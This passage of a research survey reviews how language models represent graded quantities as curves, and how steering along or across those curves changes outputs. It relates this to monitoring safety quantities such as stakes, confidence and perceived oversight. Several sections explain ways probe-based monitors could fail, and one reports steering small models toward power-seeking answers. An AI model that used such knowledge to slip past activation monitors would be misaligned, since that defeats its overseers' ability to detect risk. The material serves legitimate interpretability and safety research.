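Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, tested whether a shape found using one quantity belongs to that quantity or to a related one. They studied addition and multiplication in the three models that Kantamneni and Tegmark had used. The best-fitting shapes were usually a helix whose radius changes with the value, or a combination of two circles. They then removed related quantities from the activations and fitted the shapes again. In 81% of 1,330 cases, the evidence for the shape got no stronger, and they counted the shape as inherited from a related quantity. In 23 × 17 = 391, for instance, the final 1 depends only on 3 × 7 = 21, so a shape found for the last digit may belong to 21 instead.

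Only 46 cases passed all four tests, which required that the quantity be decodable, that its shape be well supported, that the shape belong to that quantity rather than a related one, and that the quantity affect the answer through the shape. The standard is strict, since some quantities in arithmetic are functions of others, and shapes that failed the third test affected the answer about as often as those that passed it. But safety quantities overlap in a similar way. A curve fitted to stakes might instead track the message's subject or emotional tone, and a monitor built on it would fail when the stakes don't match that subject or tone.

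### Where the curves come from

In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) propose a theory that treats a quantity as a set of values with distances between them, such as years on a timeline. They assume that each value has its own point in activation space, that the point moves smoothly as the value changes, and that every point is at distance 1 from the origin. The points then form a curve connected in the same way as the original scale, so a timeline becomes an open curve and a colour wheel becomes a closed loop, though either may be stretched and bent.

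A second assumption fixes the distances. For nearby values, the cosine similarity has to depend only on the distance d between them, as some decreasing function g(d²). For two vectors of length 1, the squared distance is 2 minus twice their cosine similarity. Since g(0) = 1, for small d this gives

squared distance in activation space = 2 − 2g(d²) ≈ −2g′(0) · d²

The length of each small step along the curve is therefore √(−2g′(0)) times the corresponding change in the quantity, so the length of any stretch of the curve is proportional to the difference in value between its ends. The straight-line distance between two far-apart points need not be proportional to that difference.

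In GPT-2, the years from 1900 to 1999 lie almost perfectly in order along a curve (rank correlation above 0.99). Recent years are more spread out, so distances along the curve don't match the number of years between them. A logarithmic scale counting back from 2019, when GPT-2 came out, fits much better (a correlation of 0.99). On that scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is almost six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901. A monitor that assumed equal spacing would therefore order the years correctly but misjudge how far apart they are, even if it followed the curve exactly.

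Modell and colleagues also suggest that representations bend because extra dimensions let the next layer compute more in one step, a reason unrelated to capacity. The next layer reads activations mostly through dot products. It can read only the value z from a straight line, but it can read any cubic function of z from a curve whose coordinates include z, z² and z³.

A second theory traces the shapes to the training text. In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues counted how often pairs of words appear near each other. Once adjusted for how common each word is, the count for two months depends almost entirely on the time between them. The adjusted count for April and June, for example, is about the same as for September and November. In a table of the adjusted counts for all twelve months, each row is the row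 above shifted by one place.

Simple word-embedding methods compress a table like this by keeping its largest components, and the components of a shifted table are always sine and cosine waves. The slowest waves are the largest. Plotting the first two components, one cosine and one sine, therefore gives a circle, and the faster waves add the ripples. If co-occurrence falls off exponentially with distance, at a rate set by a constant σ, the size of the nth wave is

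a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²π²n²))

Years have a beginning and an end, so they form an open curve instead of a loop, with slightly different waves. These predictions matched both word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and the activations of large language models.

The theory also explains why linear probes work so well on curves. A probe can add waves of different frequencies to approximate a straight line, and each further wave improves the fit. A linear probe can therefore reach a higher R² on a curve with more ripples. In the earlier half-circle example, adding a coordinate for cos 3t would raise the R² of the best linear probe from 0.986 to 0.998.

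Karkada and colleagues, who left May out of the analysis, then deleted all co-occurrences between months. The months still formed a circle in the right order, because enough other words, such as "ski" and "beach", follow the seasons to fix each month's position. This matters for safety quantities because people rarely write two levels of stakes side by side, but many words suggest high or low stakes. The tests covered the calendar, historical years and geography, so they don't show whether co-occurrence depends only on distance along a scale of stakes. The proofs apply to word embeddings, which, unlike language models, give a word the same vector in every context.

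The same statistics can produce a circle without any continuous quantity behind it. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists of 10,000 yes-or-no entries, each recording whether a particular word occurs in a passage. The twelve months nevertheless formed a circle, because months that often occur together can share dimensions and help to reconstruct each other. When the network had more dimensions, the circle disappeared and each month had its own direction.

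They call these yes-or-no entries presence-coding features, and contrast them with value-coding features, which store a number. As an example of value coding, they trained a network to output the compass direction of one American city from another. No pair of cities occurred more than once, so correlations couldn't have shaped the result. A linear probe still recovered the coordinates of unseen cities with an R² of 0.98. Keeping only the coordinate dimensions left the network 93% accurate, and removing them cut its accuracy from 98% to 22%.

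The difference matters for monitoring because a point between two presence-coding features does not necessarily represent an intermediate value. Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether the features' arrangement reflects which of them occur together, but leave open how to do this in a full language model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats their result as a competing explanation for the month and weekday circles and considers the true dimension of those features unsettled. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) argues that curved structure is compatible with one-dimensional features, as long as it can be reconstructed from how strongly each feature is active.

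### The need for known values

Fitting a curve requires labels across the whole scale. Gurnee and colleagues could generate as much labelled text as they liked for every count, because a short program can count the characters in a line. They say the method takes a lot of researchers' time, and that it is straightforward for known continuous variables but difficult for concepts that are hard to put on a scale. Even with exact labels, they didn't work out how Haiku handles uncertainty about the count.

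Modell and colleagues had to propose a scale for each quantity before testing it, and they doubt that this would work for something like emotions. A wrong scale can also pass some tests. For example, the years came out in the right order on a curve whose spacing was logarithmic.

Of the four safety quantities, only time has an obvious unit, and even then researchers know the time horizon in the prompt but not the one the model uses in its own planning. For confidence, researchers can measure how often the model's answers are right, but only over many questions. Stakes and perceived oversight have to be rated by people or other models. If a rater treats the step from 4 to 5 as larger than the step from 5 to 6, a curve fitted to the ratings will have that spacing too, even if the model's own representation does not.

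## Does following the curve matter when activations are changed?

To test whether a curve affects what a model does, researchers can steer an activation along the curve, steer it straight across, and compare the outputs. Gurnee and colleagues moved the activations for character counts only between observed averages. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues measured the outputs at 50 points along every path in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026).

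### Matching activations to outputs

The researchers asked Llama-3.1-8B questions whose answers were weekdays, months, letters or ages. For each question, they recorded the activation at the last token, at layer 28 of 32, and then averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. For example, the average for Wednesday includes the activations for "two days after Monday" and "three days after Sunday".

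They then reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA and fitted a cubic spline (a smooth curve made of cubic pieces) that passes exactly through every average. The spline forms a closed loop for weekdays and months, but has two ends for letters and ages.

A second curve, which they call the behaviour manifold, runs through the model's average outputs. Each output is a list of probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. When the answer is Friday, most of the probability goes to Friday and much of the rest to its neighbours, so the seven average outputs also form a loop. To measure how far apart two outputs p and q are, the researchers used the Hellinger distance:

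d(p, q) = √(Σ(√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²) / √2

Suppose one output gives Tuesday 0.64 and Wednesday 0.36, and another gives them 0.36 and 0.64. The square roots are 0.8 and 0.6 in the first case and 0.6 and 0.8 in the second, so the distance is 0.2. Outputs that don't overlap are at distance 1, so the direct distance from Monday to Thursday is hardly greater than from Monday to Wednesday. Adding up small steps along the behaviour curve avoids this problem.

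Distances along the two curves were closely correlated, at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. With straight-line distances between activations, the correlations fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

Any open curve through ordered values would produce part of the match for letters and ages, because the distance along it between two values is the sum of the steps between them and so grows with the number of steps. If the steps on two curves through 91 ages varied independently, with a standard deviation of half their average length, distances along the two curves would still have a correlation of about 0.98. The low figures for straight lines are more informative, and suggest that a monitor shouldn't use the straight-line distance between two activations to judge how much a quantity has changed.

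### Straight paths skip values

To steer from one value to another, the researchers replaced the model's activation with a point on one of two paths:

straight: h(t) = (1 − t)·h₀ + t·h₁

curved: h(t) = s((1 − t)·u₀ + t·u₁)

Here h₀ and h₁ are the average activations for the two values, u₀ and u₁ are their positions on the spline, and s maps a position to an activation. As t goes from 0 to 1, the first path moves at a constant rate through activation space and the second through the spline's coordinate.

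On the curved path from Monday to Thursday, the probability moved to Tuesday, then Wednesday, then Thursday. On straight paths it jumped between days that aren't neighbours, which the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of the straight paths, unrelated tokens sometimes got more probability than any single day.

Simple geometry suggests why. If the seven days were evenly spaced on a circle, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday would be 0.81 radii from Tuesday and Wednesday, the days it should represent, and 0.97 radii from Monday and Thursday. The midpoint would be only slightly closer to the right days than to the wrong ones.

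Wurgaft and colleagues measured how far each output was from the nearest point on the behaviour curve and added up these distances along each path. The totals for straight paths were 2.6 to 3 times those for curved paths. This measure ignores the order of the outputs, so a path that switched abruptly from a normal Monday output to a normal Thursday output would also have a low total. The evidence for orderly transitions therefore comes from the plotted probabilities.

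The two paths also differed in how much of the activation they replaced. The straight path replaced the whole activation with an average, while the curved path replaced only the 64-dimensional part and kept the rest of the prompt's own activation. Some of the gap may come from the information lost on the straight path, rather than from its shape.

A test in the opposite direction avoids this problem. The researchers chose a path along the behaviour curve and, starting from a straight line, searched for activations that would produce those outputs. The path they found was much closer to the activation curve. For weekdays, its R² with the curve was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. Months and letters gave similar results, but ages reached only 0.47, compared with 0.24 for the straight line. For every task except weekdays, the search also penalised vectors whose length differed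 from that of the two endpoints, which discourages cutting through the middle. The weekday result is therefore the cleanest evidence that the model's outputs depend on the curve.

All of this happened four layers before the end of the model. When Gupta and colleagues steered around the weekday circle at layer 2, the output changed in steps. They found smooth changes only at a late layer.

### Two quantities at once

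Wurgaft and colleagues also tested surfaces. They assigned unrelated words, such as "film" and "rain", to the squares of a five-by-five grid, and gave Llama a sequence of 2,048 words from a random walk between neighbouring squares. The average activations for the squares formed a curved sheet. Steering along one axis of the sheet moved the model's predictions horizontally across the grid with almost no vertical change, and steering along the other axis did the reverse. Steering in a straight line again made the predictions jump.

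The grid existed only in the prompt, so this sheet can't simply reflect how often the words appear together in the training text. Karkada and colleagues explain the circle of months that way, but a model can apparently also build such a shape while processing a prompt.

An appendix describes a surface that involves confidence. The researchers asked the larger Llama-3.1-70B to add up to 20 days to a weekday, a task on which the model becomes less certain as the number grows. They sorted the questions into four groups by the number of days added. Each group's average activations formed a circle, and the circles stacked into a curved cylinder. Steering around any of the first three circles kept the days in order, and the probability was more spread out on the circles for larger numbers.

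The researchers suggest that a developer could use this shape to adjust a model's confidence. But they only moved activations around the circles, not from one circle to another. The number of days added also rises along the cylinder, so the long axis may track that number rather than confidence.

### Changing a mean without changing the spread

Straight-line steering can have a side effect that is easy to miss. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B long series of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution (a bell curve), for example with a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of 100. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely matched the true distribution. The researchers could therefore read both the mean and the spread from these probabilities and check them.

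The activations for means from 300 to 700, with the standard deviation held at 100, formed a curve. Those for standard deviations from 20 to 200, with the mean held at 500, formed another curve at right angles to the first.

The researchers then tried to move the model's estimate from 300 to 500. The usual linear method adds half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700. When this brought the mean to 500, the spread was far above 100. Steering along a spline through the average activations kept the spread much closer to 100.

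The linear method would have looked successful to anyone who checked only the mean. For example, an even mixture of the bell curves around 300 and 700 also has a mean of 500, but its standard deviation is 224. If models represented stakes in the same way, raising a model's estimate of the stakes with the linear method could also make the estimate less certain.

A wider spread can also occur naturally. In another experiment, the series itself switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700. The model's mean adjusted quickly, but its spread widened and took about 300 tokens to settle. So new evidence also moves the model off the constant-spread curve. The spline is a good path for changing the mean alone, but it doesn't show how the model updates its own estimate.

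Two further results matter for anyone who wants to read or control such quantities:

- Probes worked only locally. A probe trained to separate means of 300 and 350 did worse the further the test values were from that pair. The researchers also trained a set of probes for nine means from 300 to 700 and steered by interpolating between them, which held the spread steady only from about 300 to 500.
- The two curves don't simply add up. The researchers tried to predict the activation for a new mean and a new spread by combining the shift along each curve, and the predictions missed the true averages. To control both quantities, a developer would probably need examples from across the whole grid of combinations.

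### Curved steering of power-seeking and corrigibility

The tasks so far have little to do with safety. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tests curved steering on four safety-relevant behaviours: power-seeking, wealth-seeking, self-awareness and corrigibility (willingness to accept correction).

Their method adds products of an activation's coordinates as extra coordinates, which can make curved shapes flat. For example, the circle x² + y² = 1 satisfies a linear equation once x² and y² are coordinates. The method runs PCA in this larger space, finds the difference between the averages of two classes, takes a straight step along it, and converts the result back into an ordinary activation. The size and direction of the change that the same step produces in the original space depend on where the activation started. Because the method doesn't fit a spline, it doesn't need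 ordered values.

The researchers tested two small models on two-way multiple-choice questions. The table gives the largest increase in the probability of the answer that shows the behaviour, in percentage points:

| Model and method | Power-seeking | Wealth-seeking | Self-awareness | Corrigibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B, straight | 16 | 15 | 14 | 21 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, curved | 47 | 28 | 24 | 17 |
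| Phi-3.5-mini, straight | 2.9 | 2.3 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, curved | 14.9 | 6.7 | 25.4 | 93.4 |

Curved steering had the larger effect in seven of the eight comparisons. But straight steering barely worked on Phi-3.5-mini, so the gains there may partly reflect a weak baseline. In free-form text the results were mixed. On Llama, straight steering raised a judge's rudeness score by 86 points out of 100, compared with 26 for curved steering. On Phi, curved steering raised it by 100 points, compared with 61 for straight steering.

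These numbers measure how far steering can push a behaviour. Because the training data has only two classes, the experiment can't test whether half a step makes a model half as power-seeking.

The gains may come from separate clusters rather than a smooth curve. When Raval and colleagues sorted the corrigibility activations into clusters, the best straight direction differed from cluster to cluster and from the overall direction. A method that adjusts its step to the starting point would do better than a single straight direction, even if no activations lay between the clusters.

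### An independent comparison

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods for locating a concept in a model's activations, including the spline used by Wurgaft and colleagues. It covers six concepts, such as animals, countries and days of the week, but tests the spline only on days because the spline needs an ordered and preferably complete set of values.

For each method, they drew random points from the shape it had found, moved the model's activation towards each point, and had the model respond to an ordinary instruction. Another language model judged whether the response mentioned the concept, read fluently and followed the instruction. A fourth score measured how many different days came up across all the responses. The final score combines the four and has a maximum of 2. For days, three of the four models scored as follows:

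| Method | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-3.5-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Best single direction | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.73 |
| Best flat subspace | 1.84 | 1.81 | 1.72 |
| Spline | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |

A single direction did clearly worse than the other methods. The spline and a flat subspace differed little, and on Llama the flat subspace did better. Appapogu and colleagues describe the spline as the best method overall for days, but on Llama and Qwen, asking in the prompt worked better. They also found that much of the flat subspaces' advantage over single directions came from centring them on the concept's average activation, so centring may matter more than following the curve.

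This doesn't contradict the earlier results, because the benchmark rewards mentioning many different days, regardless of their order. A point halfway between Monday and Tuesday scores just as well if the model writes "Saturday". The flat subspace that contains the weekday circle also contains its interior, where Wurgaft and colleagues saw the jumps, but the benchmark doesn't penalise jumps. Appapogu and colleagues also used a different layer on Llama, steering at layer 19 rather than 28, which may partly explain the spline's weaker result.

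Following the curve is useful when the steered model has to pass through the right intermediate values, or when a second quantity has to stay fixed. If the goal is only to make the model talk about a concept, a flat subspace or a prompt seems to work about as well.

### Quantities that the output doesn't list

Wurgaft and colleagues could draw a behaviour curve because every answer was a value of the quantity being studied. They say this may not work for refusal, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) or persuasion, because the output would reflect these concepts less directly.

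*Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (Oozeer, Raval and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for labelled averages and a known order. It trains a small network to place activations close together when they lead to similar outputs, then steers along the shortest paths in the resulting space. On the same four tasks, this method kept outputs closer to the behaviour curve than the baselines did for weekdays (by a factor of 12) and months (by a factor of 2.4), but did worse for letters and ages. The spline is therefore not always the best path, even for weekdays. The paper claims only that following a learned approximation gives smoother outputs than ignoring the structure, not that a true smooth manifold exists, since its data are finite and clustered.

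Even this method needs a list of tokens that stand for the values, such as the seven day names. A model handling a dangerous request doesn't normally output a level of stakes or a probability that it is being tested. A developer could ask it to rate the stakes from 1 to 10 and fit a behaviour curve to the ratings, but that would test how the model produces ratings, which may have little to do with how stakes affect the rest of its behaviour.

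A more useful test would steer the activation to an intermediate level of stakes and measure something that should change gradually, such as how often the model asks for confirmation before it deletes a file. None of these studies included this kind of test for stakes, confidence in a factual answer or perceived oversight. Rios-Sialer and colleagues have steered time preference in separate work.

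## The view that the values are separate states

On the separate-states view, the model distinguishes a limited number of values, and the analyst interpolates between them. A curve fitted through seven average activations is continuous whether or not the model ever uses the points between them.

The case for separate states depends on the finding that activations sometimes form clusters with gaps between them. Sparse autoencoders also split graded quantities into pieces, which seems to support this view, but the pieces mostly reflect how the autoencoder works.

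### How autoencoders cut up a curve

Bhalla, Fel and colleagues studied the pieces in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*. They first surveyed nine quantities in Llama-3.1-8B, using the activation at the last token of each text, at layer 19 of 32:

| Quantity | Shape | Prompt or source |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | Line | "Today it's 72 degrees Fahrenheit outside" |
| Age | Line | "They are 40 years old." |
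| Formality | Line | Texts from a study of online writing |
| Sentence length | Line | Wikipedia text |
| Political bias | One-dimensional | Texts adapted by GPT-5 |
| Years | Helix | "The date is 1984" |
| Days | Circle | "It's 9 am on Monday" |
| Colours | Bowl | A colour code, with the name left for the model to supply |
| Places | Branching tree | Coordinates, with the country left for the model to supply |

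Most of these prompts state the value outright. Formality and political bias are more like stakes, because a reader has to judge them from the text. Both turned out to be one-dimensional. However, the shapes come from PCA plots, and a footnote describes the word "manifold" as partly convention and partly hope.

The researchers then trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on the same layer. Suppose the five risk levels from earlier lie on a half circle. An autoencoder could describe them with two features, one for each coordinate, and use the same two at every level. The paper calls this capture. More exactly, a group S of features captures a curve if, for every point x on it,

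‖x − Σ zᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ ε (summing over the features in S)

where dᵢ is the direction of feature i, zᵢ is how active it is, and ε is a small error. The group can't have more features than the curve's subspace has dimensions. The autoencoder could also give each risk level its own feature, with only one active at a time, which the paper calls shattering. In a third arrangement, dilution, many features with overlapping ranges share the work and no small group is enough.

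The researchers found dilution in Llama. Reconstructions kept improving as they added features, well past the number of dimensions the shapes occupied. Among the features for calendar years, some were active for one year in every ten and tracked the last digit, while others carried information about the decade. The weekday features responded to particular days. The ten character-count features that Gurnee and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku divide a curve in much the same way.

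None of this shows that the model has separate states. An autoencoder must describe each activation with few active features, so training can push it to split even a smooth curve into pieces. The features also varied between autoencoders, although they gave points on the same shape closely matching positions. If the pieces were part of the model, different autoencoders should find roughly the same ones.

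Splitting a value across several features creates a risk for monitoring. A character-count feature that is active from 35 to 55 characters is inactive at 100. Similarly, a feature labelled "serious consequences" might become inactive when the consequences are catastrophic, because a different feature represents them. A monitor that reads only the first feature would then miss the worst cases.

To avoid this, a monitor needs the whole group of features. Bhalla and colleagues looked for such groups without labels by fitting a model of which features are active together:

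p(s) ∝ exp(Σ Jᵢⱼsᵢsⱼ + Σ hᵢsᵢ)

Here sᵢ is 1 if feature i is active and −1 if it isn't, and hᵢ accounts for how often it is active overall. Jᵢⱼ is positive if features i and j tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. Either sign can mean that the two features belong to the same curve, since features for neighbouring stretches of a curve overlap and features for distant ones don't. The method recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, as well as one nobody had been looking for, which tracks measurement error and imprecision in scientific text. The researchers still call such grouping a workaround, because features with mixed roles blur the groups.

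### Seven states on the weekday circle

The stronger form of the separate-states view concerns the model itself. Gupta and colleagues tested the continuous manifold assumption on the weekday circle, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Like Wurgaft and colleagues, they fitted a spline s through the seven average activations. They then moved the activation at the weekday's token around the spline in equal steps:

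a_new = a − c + s(u)

Here a is the original activation, c is the average for the day in the prompt, and u is the position on the spline. The prompts were ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." Wurgaft and colleagues instead used arithmetic questions that the model has to answer with a weekday, and this requirement could make any representation look discrete.

When the researchers steered at layer 2 in equal steps, the output changed little near each weekday and quickly between weekdays, so the total change rose like a staircase. When they steered at layer 28, the output changed smoothly. Wurgaft and colleagues had steered at that late layer, which explains their smooth transitions. When the researchers steered the weekday's token at layer 2 on Wurgaft and colleagues' arithmetic questions, the staircase appeared again.

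The second measurement used the Jacobian, a table of how much each number y in a late activation changes per small change in each number x in an early one:

Jᵢⱼ = ∂yᵢ/∂xⱼ, overall sensitivity = √(Σ Jᵢⱼ²)

The researchers computed this sensitivity at points on, inside and outside the circle. It had seven minima, one at each weekday, and the regions of low sensitivity continued outwards like the spokes of a wheel. This fits an earlier experiment on Mistral 7B, in which Engels and colleagues placed the activation at many points around the circle's centre and found that the model's answer depended on the angle.

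The next table divides the sensitivity between weekdays by the sensitivity at weekdays, so 1 means no difference:

| Model | All directions | Along the circle | Towards or away from the centre | Random direction off the circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.12 | 3.71 | 1.14 | 1.09 |
| Mistral 7B | 1.30 | 6.68 | 1.39 | 1.25 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.01 | 1.34 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

The effect is large along the circle in Llama and Mistral. Across all directions it is only 12% in Llama, and GPT-2 XL shows almost none. The staircase is therefore well supported in two models. The claim that the gaps lie outside the model's normal range of activations relies more on the weaker figures across all directions.

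Gupta and colleagues tested whether the seven peaks simply reflect the vocabulary's seven names for days by removing the weekday tokens from the output and measuring again. The effect shrank considerably, but the seven peaks remained. The tokens whose scores followed the sevenfold pattern most closely weren't related to weekdays.

### Activation plateaus

The argument from sensitivity depends on activation plateaus, which are regions where small changes to an activation barely affect the output. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) mapped them by taking two prompts that differ only in the last word and mixing their activations, A and B, after the first layer:

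d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(A + α(B − A))‖

F is the rest of the model, and α goes from 0 to 1. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". For pairs like this, the output hardly changed at first as α increased, then jumped, then hardly changed again. For "cloud of mist" and "cloud of dust", it changed at a nearly constant rate. The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and untrained models had none.

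In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built artificial activations by adding up dictionary features, and these don't have such plateaus around them. This is some evidence that low sensitivity distinguishes the activations a model normally produces, and Gupta and colleagues use it that way, but there are several reasons for caution.

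The result depends on the layer. Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, found that in GPT-2 Large, each additional layer between the change and the measurement made the plateaus flatter and the jump sharper. The MLPs were responsible, since holding their outputs fixed removed the plateaus, while holding attention outputs fixed had little effect. A smooth response at layer 28 may therefore mean only that little processing remains, as Gupta and colleagues argue. By the same reasoning, the staircase at layer 2 may mean that later MLPs round a continuous value to the nearest day.

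A threshold produces the same pattern. Suppose a model represents stakes x continuously from 0 to 1 and asks for confirmation with probability

p = σ(10(x − 0.5))

The slope of p is 10p(1 − p), which is 2.5 at stakes of 0.5 and 0.066 at stakes of 0 or 1. The output is about 38 times more sensitive at 0.5, although the model represents that value just as it represents 0 and 1. A developer who looked only at sensitivity would conclude that the model had two states.

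Not all models have plateaus. Janiak and colleagues saw them in the GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama families as well as the two they studied in detail, but not in Gemma. Gupta and colleagues accept that researchers don't yet know what causes plateaus or how reliably they mark normal activations, so they also looked for inputs that would fill the gaps between the days.

### Looking for something between the days

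Late times of day shift the activation towards the next day, but much less than they would if the circle were a clock for the whole week. Engels and colleagues found such a shift with "very late on Monday", and Gupta and colleagues found one of at most 6.3 degrees with prompts such as "It was 9 pm on Monday." Neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, so on a weekly clock a time close to midnight should be nearly halfway to the next day, or 22 to 30 degrees. Phrases about the weather, such as "very rainy", caused shifts about as large as the time of day did.

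The model does represent the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between the average activations for different hours lay outside the plane of the weekday circle. The researchers tested what changes the predicted hour, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation halfway to the next or previous day changed the prediction by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving it the same distance along the direction from early to late, with that direction's component along the circle removed, shifted the prediction 1.8 hours earlier or 1.1 hours later.

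Points between days might instead represent uncertainty about which day it is. The researchers wrote 6,720 prompts such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", with five levels from certainty about one day to certainty about the other. As the prompts became less certain, the activation moved towards the centre of the circle, along the line from the centre to one of the two days. At an even split it was 21 to 27% closer to the centre than at full certainty, and its angle from the nearest day's line had hardly changed. Five other ways of expressing uncertainty, including percentages and odds, gave similar results. But for neighbouring days, the two lines were too close together to separate the clusters cleanly.

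Averaging the activations would have hidden this. Suppose half the activations for "Monday or Wednesday" lie at Monday and half at Wednesday. If the days are evenly spaced on a circle, the average lies exactly in Tuesday's direction, at 62% of the radius, where there are no activations. Similarly, if a model treats each message in a set as either trivial or catastrophic, the average could look like moderate stakes.

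The last search used ordinary web text. Gupta and colleagues collected 49,678 excerpts of 16 tokens, each ending in a weekday, and fitted the plane of the circle on about a third of them. In the rest, activations for the same day were widely scattered. They were typically 0.65 of the circle's radius from that day's average, and the averages for neighbouring days were only 0.90 of the radius apart. In a plot, activations seemed to fill the gaps between days.

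The scatter came mostly from context. For each excerpt, the researchers replaced the final weekday with each of the other six and subtracted the average of the seven activations. This would remove any shift that the earlier text had added to all seven, but not a rotation around the circle, because the shifts from a rotation roughly cancel in the average. After the subtraction, the scatter fell to 0.23 and the activations formed seven clusters.

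Monitors have the same problem, because the rest of the text can shift an activation almost as much as a change in value does. They usually can't use the same remedy, since they receive only one version of each message.

### A circle that the model doesn't add with

If the points on a circle act as separate labels, the model may never use their order. For example, Llama-3.1-8B has a month circle but answers month questions by ordinary addition. Feucht and colleagues traced the addition to 28 neurons in the MLP of layer 18, about 0.2% of the neurons there. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in that MLP left accuracy at 86%.

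The model uses subsets of the same neurons for questions about weekdays, months and hours. The circles these neurons write to have periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal arithmetic, rather than 7, 12 or 24. A sum of 9 and a sum of 21 therefore stay distinct at this layer, although both stand for September. This separation also explains some wrong answers, in which the model computed the correct sum but then converted it into the wrong month. When the model got a month question wrong, copying the activation into an addition prompt revealed the correct sum 63% of the time.

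This is consistent with the result of Engels and colleagues, who changed the answer by changing the position on the weekday circle. They intervened at the day's token, mostly in early layers, where the circle represents which day the question is about. Llama could read the day from the circle, convert it to a number, and get the answer without moving around the circle. Swapping one observed value for another can't show whether the model treats the value as a label or as a position on a scale.

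The account has gaps. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and questions that add to a date. A model might still use the order of the circle for other questions, such as how many days there are between Monday and Thursday. To steer the sum through the decimal circles, they also had to make the positions ten times larger than normal, which suggests that other parts of the activation matter too.

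### Quantities that were continuous to begin with

Weekdays are a hard case for the continuous view because language has only seven values for them. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge this and leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. Their results are a good reason not to trust a fitted curve on its own, but they are weak evidence that a model divides stakes or confidence into separate states. In their own experiments, the time of day, which is continuous, had a direction that shifted the predicted hour.

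Other studies have looked at continuous quantities, though none with the full set of weekday tests. Bhalla and colleagues steered between neighbouring averages for temperature and colour at layer 19. For temperature, the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly" and "hot" changed smoothly. Twelve layers remained after layer 19, so this is better evidence of continuity than smooth steering just before the output.

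Sarfati and colleagues used number series in which the intermediate means were real inputs. They could approximate their probe for a mean of 350 by interpolating between the probes for 300 and 400. They point out that such interpolation wouldn't work with probes for unordered categories such as cats, dogs and horses. However, they compared straight and curved steering at the last layer, where the weekday circle would probably look smooth too.

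A quantity can also be continuous with a few jumps. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured distances between activations for numbers in six models and compared them with two formulas. One used only the difference in logarithms. The other added a fixed step for pairs on different sides of 10:

distance(x, y) = |log x − log y| + 1 if x and y are on different sides of 10

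distance(x, y) = |log x − log y| otherwise

The formula with the step fitted better at every layer in the main analysis, in all six models. A step at 100 improved the fit much more, but there was no comparable jump at 15 or 150, or for temperatures at about 22°C, where "cold" changes to "hot".

The jumps therefore seem to come from how people write numbers, and having words for two categories isn't enough to split a scale. A change in the number of tokens can't fully explain the jumps, because Llama 3 has single tokens for both 9 and 10. The distances alone don't show whether behaviour also jumps, but a stakes probe's output could plausibly change more between 99 and 100 casualties than between 98 and 99.

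Finally, models can respond sensibly to points that no text produces. *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous* (2025) describes experiments that mix the embeddings of two words, such as "cats" and "dogs". The models treated the mixture as an animal, and their answer to whether it meows depended on the proportions. Sensible behaviour at an intermediate point is therefore not enough to show that the model uses that point in practice.

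### Tests for any graded quantity

The weekday experiments and their weaknesses suggest eight tests. The example here is stakes, but the tests apply equally to confidence, time and perceived oversight.

1. Label examples from the whole scale, including the middle, and plot individual activations as well as averages. If the activations form two clusters, an average can fall in the empty space between them.
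2. Change the value and keep the rest of the text the same, then subtract the average over the versions. For stakes, the request could always be to delete a file, with the file ranging from an old shopping list to a hospital's only copy of its patient records. If the versions use numbers, avoid crossing 10 or 100.
3. Make changes that shouldn't matter, such as mentioning the weather, and check that they move the activation much less along the curve than the quantity does.
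4. Measure how much of the variation due to the quantity lies in the curve's subspace. If nearly all of it lies outside, as with the time of day, the curve represents something else.
5. Steer along the curve in equal steps at an early, a middle and a late layer. The evidence for continuity is strongest if behaviour changes gradually, and in the right order, when many layers remain. Use several measures of behaviour, because any one of them may have a threshold.
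6. Repeat the steering with pushes of the same size in a random direction and in the best direction off the curve. The push along the curve should have a larger effect than the random one. If the off-curve push works much better, the model probably reads the quantity from there.
7. Compare sensitivity at the labelled values with sensitivity between them, in several directions. First check that the model has plateaus between clearly different prompts, and don't treat low sensitivity as proof of a separate state.
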